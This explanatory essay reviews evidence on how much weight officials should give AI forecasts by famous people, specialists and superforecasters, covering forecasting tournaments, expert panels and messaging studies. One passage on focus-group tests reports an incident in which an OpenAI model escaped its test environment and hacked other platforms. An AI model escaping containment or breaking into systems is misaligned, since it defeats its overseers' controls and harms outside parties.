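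This is some reassurance that legislators don't attend hearings just because a witness is famous. But committees choose their witnesses, and if chairs tend to invite celebrities to hearings that members would otherwise skip, a celebrity could draw a few extra members without raising attendance above average. Attendance also doesn't show whether the members who came believed what they heard.

Celebrity witnesses may also bring less publicity than committee chairs hope. In *Stars on Capitol Hill*, Strine studied celebrity witnesses between 1973 and 1999 and found that their committees got no more coverage in *The New York Times* than other committees. Powerful "prestige" committees, and chairs whose politics were far from the mainstream, seemed most likely to invite them. In one hearing that Strine examined closely, members treated the celebrities better than the other witnesses. This could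 be the halo effect, but a single hearing is thin evidence, and members can treat a witness well without believing the testimony.

### Warnings aimed at the public

Famous people can also influence legislators indirectly, by changing what voters want. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether the messenger matters to voters when the subject is AI. They had funding from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a Canadian public body. They showed 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its environmental harms, or no text. The texts came from either a scientist or the news media. Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and those who saw no text gave an average rating of 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved that rating.

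| Text | From a scientist | From the news media |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Harms | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The text's claims influenced readers strongly, but the messenger barely mattered. Of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. However, the journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so readers had reason to think that both versions rested on the same research. The experiment did not test how readers would respond to someone like a film star giving his own opinion.

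Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that prominent people's warnings about extinction have failed to interest the public in regulation. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks, and the paper names no funder. Its evidence is mainly Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when many prominent people signed a statement on the subject, but were rare even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

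Search counts are a poor measure of political interest, as Trippenbach and colleagues partly concede. People can support a law without ever searching for it, and nobody knows how many searches there would have been without the warnings. The data also end in September 2025, before the Politico poll in which most Americans saw a real risk of extinction.

The same team asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay, reports a similar result from a British trial in March 2026. The research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, and extinction did least to make them willing to act. Both studies compared topics, so they don't show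 how much a famous name adds to a message. Mobilising people also doesn't make a message more likely to be true, so officials who ranked dangers by these results would put job losses above extinction without learning how likely either is.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) most directly compares citing famous people with citing facts, but it is also the weakest evidence. In July and August 2026, Engagious held focus groups in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model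 had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With this script, risks that had sounded like conjecture seemed real to both groups.

The incident may well have been more persuasive than the names, but the focus groups can't show that. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, such as adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a client, and people in a focus group influence one another. Engagious was also looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, so it had no reason to look hard for results that would undermine that message.

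In the first round, participants supported all six proposed safety measures, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei had not alarmed conservative participants, but this made little difference to the policies they wanted.

The incident itself is better evidence than a quotation, because investigators can examine what the model did, but officials should also be careful with it. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, but a single break-in doesn't show how often models escape or how fast their abilities are growing.

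### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies a speaker's fame and AI expertise separately and measures how policymakers respond. Researchers could run one by recruiting famous and little-known AI specialists, and famous and little-known outsiders. They would need several people of each kind, so that the result didn't depend on one person's politics or charm. Everyone would sign the same forecast, for example that AI will complete a specified research project without help by the end of 2028. Officials would read it with the name and an accurate biography of one randomly chosen signer, except for a control group, who would read it with no name. Other signers could endorse the opposite forecast, to test whether fame helps sceptics as much as it helps people raising the alarm.

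Officials would estimate the probability of the event before and after reading the forecast. They would then divide a fixed number of committee hours between AI and other issues. Half of them could also see the test results behind the forecast. If a famous name influenced only the officials who hadn't seen the results, those officials were probably using fame as a substitute for evidence. Over the following year, the researchers could check whether the officials had called hearings, hired staff or introduced bills.

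The main obstacle is finding enough officials. In the study of invented experts' biographies, public recognition raised trust by 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 3,900 officials, more than half of all the state legislators in the United States. A real celebrity's effect might be much larger. With 232 officials, as in Bergan's experiment, researchers would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.37 standard deviations, which is well below the effect of Vernon Smith's name on reviewers. To test whether fame makes people overlook a lack of expertise, they would need about four times as many officials, because they would have to compare the effect of expertise among famous speakers with its effect among unknown ones.

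## The record of past technology predictions by public figures

Famous people's predictions would deserve officials' attention if they came true more often than other people's. Popular lists of bad predictions suggest the opposite. These lists often quote Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, as saying that the world needed about five computers, though nobody has found evidence that he said it.

Even an accurate list of public figures' failed predictions would prove little. If 100 prominent people each made 20 predictions and 95% came true, there would still be 100 failures to list. The compiler also knows how things turned out, and can interpret a vague remark in whichever way makes it wrong. An admirer could use the same method to compile a list of successful predictions. Neither list would show how less famous people would have done on the same questions.

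Scoring a prediction fairly requires a stated probability as well as an event and a date. The usual measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 90% prediction scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The score also needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the score someone could get without any insight, for example by predicting no change or extending a line on a graph. Without a baseline, someone who predicts every evening that there will be no earthquake the next day would appear skilled because they are nearly always right.

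Luck also makes a public figure's record hard to judge. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, said in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025) that a poker player who reads opponents correctly 60% of the time, instead of 50%, has a huge edge. But an observer would have to score about 190 of that player's calls to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the player from someone who guesses. Hardly any public figure has made that many checkable predictions about AI.

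### Systematic attempts to keep score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to meeting these standards. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected about 82,000 probability estimates from them over almost two decades. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would stay about the same, rise or fall. Tetlock scored the experts' *calibration*, which is how closely their probabilities matched how often the events happened. He also scored how well their probabilities distinguished events that happened from those that didn't.

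On average, the experts Tetlock studied did slightly worse than someone who gave all three answers the same probability. Simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, beat them. The experts did about as well outside their specialities as inside them. Those the media consulted most tended to be less accurate than obscure ones, mainly because they were more overconfident. Tetlock's explanation is that producers and editors want speakers with one big idea and few doubts, who tend to forecast badly.

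Tetlock's results weaken the case for officials simply preferring specialists. But the people forecasting outside their speciality were still professional analysts who followed world affairs closely, and most actors and film directors don't follow AI that closely. The link between fame and error may also not carry over to AI. Tetlock's experts were well known for their commentary, while Geoffrey Hinton first became well known for his research. Tetlock also asked about politics and economics, where a laboratory result seldom settles a question. His finding is a good reason not to give people extra credit for appearing on television, but a weaker reason to trust them less for it.

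Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each date to a single year. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That pattern would arise if people chose dates close enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to hold them to.

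Armstrong and Sotala could measure how much the predictions agreed, but they could score only those whose dates had passed. Reducing a page of speculation to a single year also takes some guesswork, and the people who built the collection probably found bold predictions more easily than dull ones. Still, as of 2012, AI researchers' predictions on this question seemed to deserve no more weight than other people's. Today's researchers forecast over shorter periods and have far more data, so their predictions may deserve more.

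Two other projects graded predictions about technology in general. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded old non-fiction predictions by three science-fiction writers. After excluding ambiguous cases, Arb found that Arthur C. Clarke got 129 of 277 right (47%), Isaac Asimov 23 of 52 (44%) and Robert Heinlein 13 of 54 (24%). A coin toss is the wrong benchmark for these scores, because a specific prediction about life decades later can fail in many ways. Arb had no better benchmark, because nobody had asked ordinary engineers of the period the same questions. The writers also gave no probabilities, and the grades depend on how generous the grader is. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has graded futurists himself, thought Arb had been too generous.

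*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviews 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called "very likely" in 1967. Kahn was a nuclear strategist, so he was an outsider on most of them. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived by 2000, when about 90 should have if "very likely" meant 90%. But about 80% of the predictions in computing and communications came true, which Albright attributes to steady long-run trends in that field. The study covers a single list, and the panel had to decide what counted as arriving. Still, it suggests that an outsider who follows a well-measured trend may do better than one who relies on a general sense of where the world is going.

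### Errors in both directions

Famous predictions can show how well-informed people go wrong, though not how often prominent people do. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, knew as much about it in 1933 as anyone alive. That September, *The Times* reported him telling a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". He was right about the experiments he was discussing, which fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. But in 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium with neutrons, a reaction that can sustain itself, and the first reactor ran four years later. Nuclear plants now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity.

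Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, made a similar mistake about language models. On a podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering that question correctly. LeCun had chosen the example himself, though he may be right if he replies that a correct answer doesn't prove any grasp of the physical world. He was a specialist in how such models learn, but his prediction also depended on what billions of pages of text contain, and nobody was a specialist in that.

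Herbert Simon erred the other way when he predicted, in *The Shape of Automation* (1965), that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had helped write one of the first AI programs and was a specialist on what computers could do with logic puzzles, but he was an outsider on most of the work people do. More than forty years after his deadline, machines can do some of the hardest intellectual work, including important open problems in mathematics, as the forecaster de Neufville points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Ordinary office work has proved harder to automate. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's running list of news relevant to AI predictions, includes an August report that Meta had dropped a plan to cut some teams by 60% as part of a shift to AI agents.

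People usually quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists without its deadlines. He said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, so even the longer deadline ran out in late 2026. An August 2026 article found that the job had been transformed but not replaced. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes what he knew as a specialist, but it is a much narrower claim than the one he made in 2016. Hospitals that acted on the original claim would have ended up short of doctors.

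Elon Musk promised in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla missed both deadlines. It opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but Waymo, a competitor, offered them before Tesla did. Musk had better access to Tesla's test results than almost anyone, but he isn't a specialist in machine vision, and he was selling cars whose price partly depended on the promise. Someone who makes the same prediction every year will eventually be right, so anyone evaluating that person's record should also count the years in which the prediction was wrong.

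All of these people knew the technology of their time fairly well. Rutherford and LeCun seem to have assumed that future methods would share the limits of the current one. Simon, Hinton and Musk seem to have assumed that once machines could do the part of the job these forecasters understood best, the rest would soon follow. An official can therefore ask a sceptic which method the claimed limit applies to, and an optimist which parts of the job the machine still can't do.

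### Nate Silver against Tyler Cowen

Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen provided a rarer kind of test, because they answered the same question about AI with numbers. On his podcast in July 2024, Cowen asked when an AI would be as good as one of Tetlock's *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. The transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)* (2024) includes both answers. When they returned to the question a year later, Cowen recalled both answers inaccurately, and Silver didn't correct him.

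| Speaker | Forecast in July 2024 | Cowen's version of it in July 2025 | Forecast in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | Three to four years, "maybe even two" | Two to three years | One to two years |
| Silver | 15 or 20 years | At least 10 to 15 years | "Probably about right" |

Cowen's summary shortened his own forecast by a year and Silver's by five. He also recalled saying that AI would win a gold medal at the Math Olympiad within a year, as it had just done. But in 2024 he had said that somebody working on the problem had forecast this, that the forecast could be wrong, and that he would take it seriously. He had passed on a specialist's prediction with sensible caution, and a year later he remembered it as his own unqualified claim. Anyone scoring past predictions has to check the original transcript, even though he may well have misremembered innocently.

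The question requires knowledge of both forecasting and AI, and neither Silver nor Cowen specializes in both. Silver, who forecasts for a living, thought the skill depends on life experience and on reacting to a changing world. He also pointed out that language models were terrible at poker. Cowen thought that superforecasters were "not Einsteins", just disciplined people with good methods, and that AI could learn those methods.

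In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explicitly addressed the disagreement in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems give probabilities for hundreds of future events. Half the questions come from data series such as inflation rates, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. On a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani and colleagues concluded that Cowen was closer to being right.

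GPT-4.5's score was less impressive than it looked, because the test gave the model the current market forecasts and it mostly copied them. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. But models that weren't given the forecasts were improving even faster on the same kind of question, by 0.036 a year.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than the trend implied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, has several models search for information, make forecasts and check one another's reasoning. It scored below the superforecasters overall, but if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would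 put it at least this far behind about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15%, so they may well be slightly worse than the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The comparison has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so no superforecaster has answered the questions given to today's systems, and statisticians have to compare the two groups by estimating how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes the use of this old baseline in *Not So Fast*. It adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. It also objects that the institute never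 checked whether the new systems still copy the markets.

Good Judgment prefers a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market, which superforecasters had consistently beaten. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s, and the AI's was at one point below 90%. The superforecasters' Brier score for that decision was therefore better than the AI's by only about 0.01. The firm also has an obvious interest in the answer, though its point about the old baseline is sound.

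The comparison may be unfair to the AI systems too. A commenter on another website, where the Forecasting Research Institute had also published the October 2025 post, objected that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so a model that matches it may already be better than a typical superforecaster.

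Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the old baseline by testing people and AI systems on the same new questions. It compares ten professional forecasters, whom it selects for past accuracy, with a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus picked the spring 2026 bots by their results on other questions to avoid rewarding luck. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together, which also addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone.

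On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 50%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
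|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

When Silver said in July 2025 that his forecast was about right, the results in this table up to that point showed the bots falling further behind. The gap then almost vanished within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were still ahead in summer 2026, but by far too little to rule out chance. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08, so only the best systems have caught up.

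Whether Cowen or Silver was right depends partly on the wording of the question. In 2024 Cowen asked about an AI as good as *one* superforecaster, which is easier to match than a crowd's median or a team of ten. On Wilson's ranking of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Bots took the other four, ahead of the remaining four professionals. Some of the 274 bots will have been lucky, but if the professionals are roughly as good as superforecasters, Cowen's "maybe even two" years looks right, and his main forecast of three to four years will probably be slightly too slow. Silver's 15 or 20 years meant 2039 at the earliest. He could be right only if the question required AI to win clearly against the best human teams, and neither he nor Cowen said that it did.

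It is not yet known whether AI will clearly outperform humans at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are specialists and sceptics, have predicted that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of what those humans fail to predict is chance. They would expect parity. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay, quotes their prediction and finds no decisive argument against it. They gave no date, but the essay suggests a reasonable one: two years should be enough to settle whether AI stops at the human level or goes well past it.

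### How much credit one success earns

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that Cowen is a reliable guide to AI progress. A reliable guide might get a call like this right 70% of the time, and an unreliable one 40%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.75, and Cowen's success raises her estimate to 43%. Under the same assumptions, Silver's miss would lower an equal estimate for him to 18%. Cowen would need six independent successes like this in total to pass 90%.

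His successes so far are probably not independent of each other. Both his forecast about superforecasters and his interest in the Math Olympiad come from the view that AI is improving quickly and will continue to do so. Many of his predictions will therefore turn out right or wrong together, depending on whether that progress continues. An official who counts each success as separate evidence makes the same mistake as one who counts ten people repeating a single source as ten sources.

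Cowen's prediction should also be compared with simple trend extrapolation. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who forecast AI by extending lines on graphs had long expected it to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Anyone who had followed them would have done as well as Cowen. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey, by February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to win on ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes this summary but argues that the full report gives a very different picture. Cowen deserves some credit for committing to his prediction in 2024, when the bots were well behind, but its success is better evidence for extending the trend over a few years than for his judgment.

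Silver's miss shows that being good at a skill doesn't make someone good at predicting when machines will acquire it. It isn't evidence that he is bad at forecasting elections. De Neufville made a similar mistake but corrected it faster. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, which was probably true then, and he doubted that they were the right tool for forecasting. By August 2026 he thought the models were close to competing with those forecasters.

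He now thinks hard-to-explain judgment matters less than he had believed, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. One AI system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question. He works with the company that built it, which gives him better evidence and a reason to be impressed. Publicly changing one's mind when the evidence changes, while leaving the old claim in view, is probably a better sign of a useful adviser than correctly predicting one date.

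### Predictions decades ahead

Silver and Cowen chose a question that a test could settle within a few years. Many claims about AI concern a much more distant future, and nobody can check them before governments have to act. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that AI developers have no special authority over such claims, because the answers depend on things that technical knowledge can't settle. People disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

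Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, describe that last disagreement as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress accelerates if new ideas make further ideas easier to find faster than new obstacles appear, stagnates if obstacles multiply faster, and stays roughly steady if the two keep pace. Some economists have found that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years, which would suggest that obstacles are multiplying faster. People who expect acceleration reply that when one technology levels off, another that improves faster replaces it. Knowing how to train a language model isn't enough to tell which side is right.

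Past long-range forecasts give little reason to trust predictions of either endless growth or a plateau. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, though he said the figure was only notional. Internet use has since passed 90% in the United States. Both men fitted a curve to real data, as Bastani and colleagues did, but Adams extended his for more than a century and Modis chose a shape with a built-in ceiling. A trend that holds for a year or two may not be a good guide to the next thirty years.

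Long-range predictions can also affect what happens. Fisher and Severini point out that if enough companies and governments believe that human-level AI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, which makes it more likely. A warning can instead persuade people to prevent what it describes. Someone who scored these predictions later would give too much credit to people whose forecasts helped bring about the outcome, and too little to people whose warnings helped prevent it.

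Fisher and Severini want debates about AI to include far more political theorists and philosophers, including those who study history, science, technology and knowledge. They make a good case that developers lack authority on the distant future, but they don't check any forecasts against outcomes, so they don't show that anyone else has that authority. The experts Tetlock studied, some of whom were political scientists, forecast badly even a few years ahead. Philosophers and political theorists may be more useful for finding hidden assumptions in forecasts than for making better forecasts. For most policy purposes, whether a machine can do the work matters much more than whether it is truly intelligent.

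Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate and someone who expects it to stagnate should disagree about something measurable in the next two years. A committee can ask each of them to name that outcome and give its probability, then wait for the result before relying on either person's predictions for 2050.

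## How accurate specialists and trained forecasters have been about AI

Committees often have to decide before the outcome is known, so they have to rely on someone's forecast. The prominent people in the previous section made some bad mistakes, but that is a reason to discount their forecasts only if someone else's are better. The obvious candidates are specialists and superforecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

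The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* directly compares specialists with trained forecasters. From June to October 2022, the institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI questions tested who could foresee the surge in AI progress before most people noticed it.

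Four of those questions were about AI's results on well-known tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
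| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI, the superforecasters badly. On the olympiad question, the specialists' forecast has a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters' about 0.95, where lower is better. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

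These results are also weak evidence for relying on the specialists. All four came from the same surge in language models, so they count for little more than a single result, and the ratio of the two averages is only about 2.5. If the four were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in the specialists' favour.

The specialists' advantage on AI may reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field rather than insight. On green technology, both groups in the same tournament made the opposite error and expected too much progress, and the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and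 specialists 600,000. Across all the questions in their own fields, specialists were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters.

Both groups clearly beat the public. The institute gave the questions to a sample of educated people, whose typical score would have ranked in about the bottom 3% of the tournament. But individual specialists and superforecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. That makes the result less relevant to AI, where predicting no change would have missed everything in the table. The trend rule is the more serious comparison. The median of many participants' forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not clearly beat that rule.

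The institute also hoped the short-term questions would show whose views on long-term risk deserve trust. But the most accurate participants were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about a catastrophe by 2100 than the least accurate, so the results so far do not favor either side. Only 38 questions had answers, and few of them concerned AI, so a link between accuracy and worry may still appear after the next batch in 2030.

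### A panel that answers every month

The tournament collected its forecasts once, shortly before AI changed quickly. The institute now also runs a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, which 339 experts answered: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and twelve panellists have appeared on *Time*'s list of the most influential people in the field. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

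These are the sort of people a committee would call as witnesses, but only 280 of the about 4,000 people on the institute's lists completed a survey. Panellists' recommendations brought in others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the original target group but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of that group but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for this, and the results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. For example, the laboratory researchers who had time for a survey may know less about unreleased models than those who didn't.

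Each question comes with background, past figures and a rule for deciding the answer. Panellists give a probability for a yes-or-no event and three numbers for a quantity. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would most likely assist with about 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a one-in-four chance of 9% or less and a one-in-four chance of more than 28%. Experts earn about $2,000 a year for taking part, and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-explained answers.

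The public's median forecast for work hours was 10%. Across 68 forecasts that bear on the speed of AI progress, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% and more in 21%. The four kinds of expert hardly differed from one another. Economists gave much the same answers as computer scientists, which counts against the view that only computer scientists can forecast AI. But the experts may all be reading the same news, in which case the panel provides much less evidence than 339 independent opinions would.

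Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about these effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. A committee worried about jobs might therefore learn more by questioning economists about the effects than by trying to work out the arrival date.

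### The scenario question

The institute misreported one of the panel's first results. In the first survey, panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, ranging from a slow scenario in which AI is a capable assistant to a rapid one in which it can surpass the best human minds and compress years of research into days or weeks. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

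But the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description, in December 2030, as the best match for reality. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if she was also certain that "rapid" would lose. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 45% of the votes doesn't give the candidate a 45% chance of winning. Critics on an online forum pointed this out, and within a month the institute had reworded the result as a forecast of how the panel would vote. An official who had put 23% into a risk assessment as a probability would have misused it, since no expert had given it as one.

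The critics also objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, and that panellists couldn't choose a slower one. A co-author of the report replied that panellists could pick the slow scenario as the "best match" even if they expected less progress. The objection is less pressing now, because AI in the slow scenario rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, while actual AI systems were already finding them in mathematics by late 2026.

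Later surveys use the same descriptions more sensibly, as conditions for other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey about catastrophes in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the next survey, from June and July, which was about benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. An official can combine these forecasts with someone else's view of how fast AI will progress. But only one of the scenarios can happen, so nobody will ever be able to score the forecasts for the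 others.

### The panel and the company heads

The heads of the leading AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel does. Murphy and colleagues collected their predictions. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, predicting five to ten years.

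The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's own AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. A system counted as AGI only if it was on the market and outperformed a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. People who quote 2050 tend to leave out that condition. An expert who gave all of these median answers would put the chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039 and about 40% by 2050.

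Company heads and panellists define AGI differently, so the exact gap between their dates means little. Predictions about jobs are easier to compare. In August 2025, Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert instead expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that the recent trend implied.

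So far, the company heads have been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five bold predictions by September 2026, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The four failures were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's about superhuman intelligence, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't fairly estimate how often company heads are right. It also counts near misses as failures. Judging by Kokotajlo's Senate testimony, Amodei's prediction was at most about a year early for the leading companies.

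The widest gap concerns catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with the experts' 2% estimate for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The comparison is rough because Amodei said things might go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, while the panel was considering a specific number of deaths. But differences in wording are unlikely to explain all of a twelvefold gap. The tournament's results on long-term risk also mean that nobody can settle the disagreement by checking who did better on short-term questions.

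### Forecasts that events overtook

The panel's short-term forecasts have also been wrong, but unlike the company heads, the panel underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI's best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years early. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different ones, so on that view AI as a whole had gained only two problems. This is a fair criticism of the test, but the forecast that this score would take until 2030 was still wrong.

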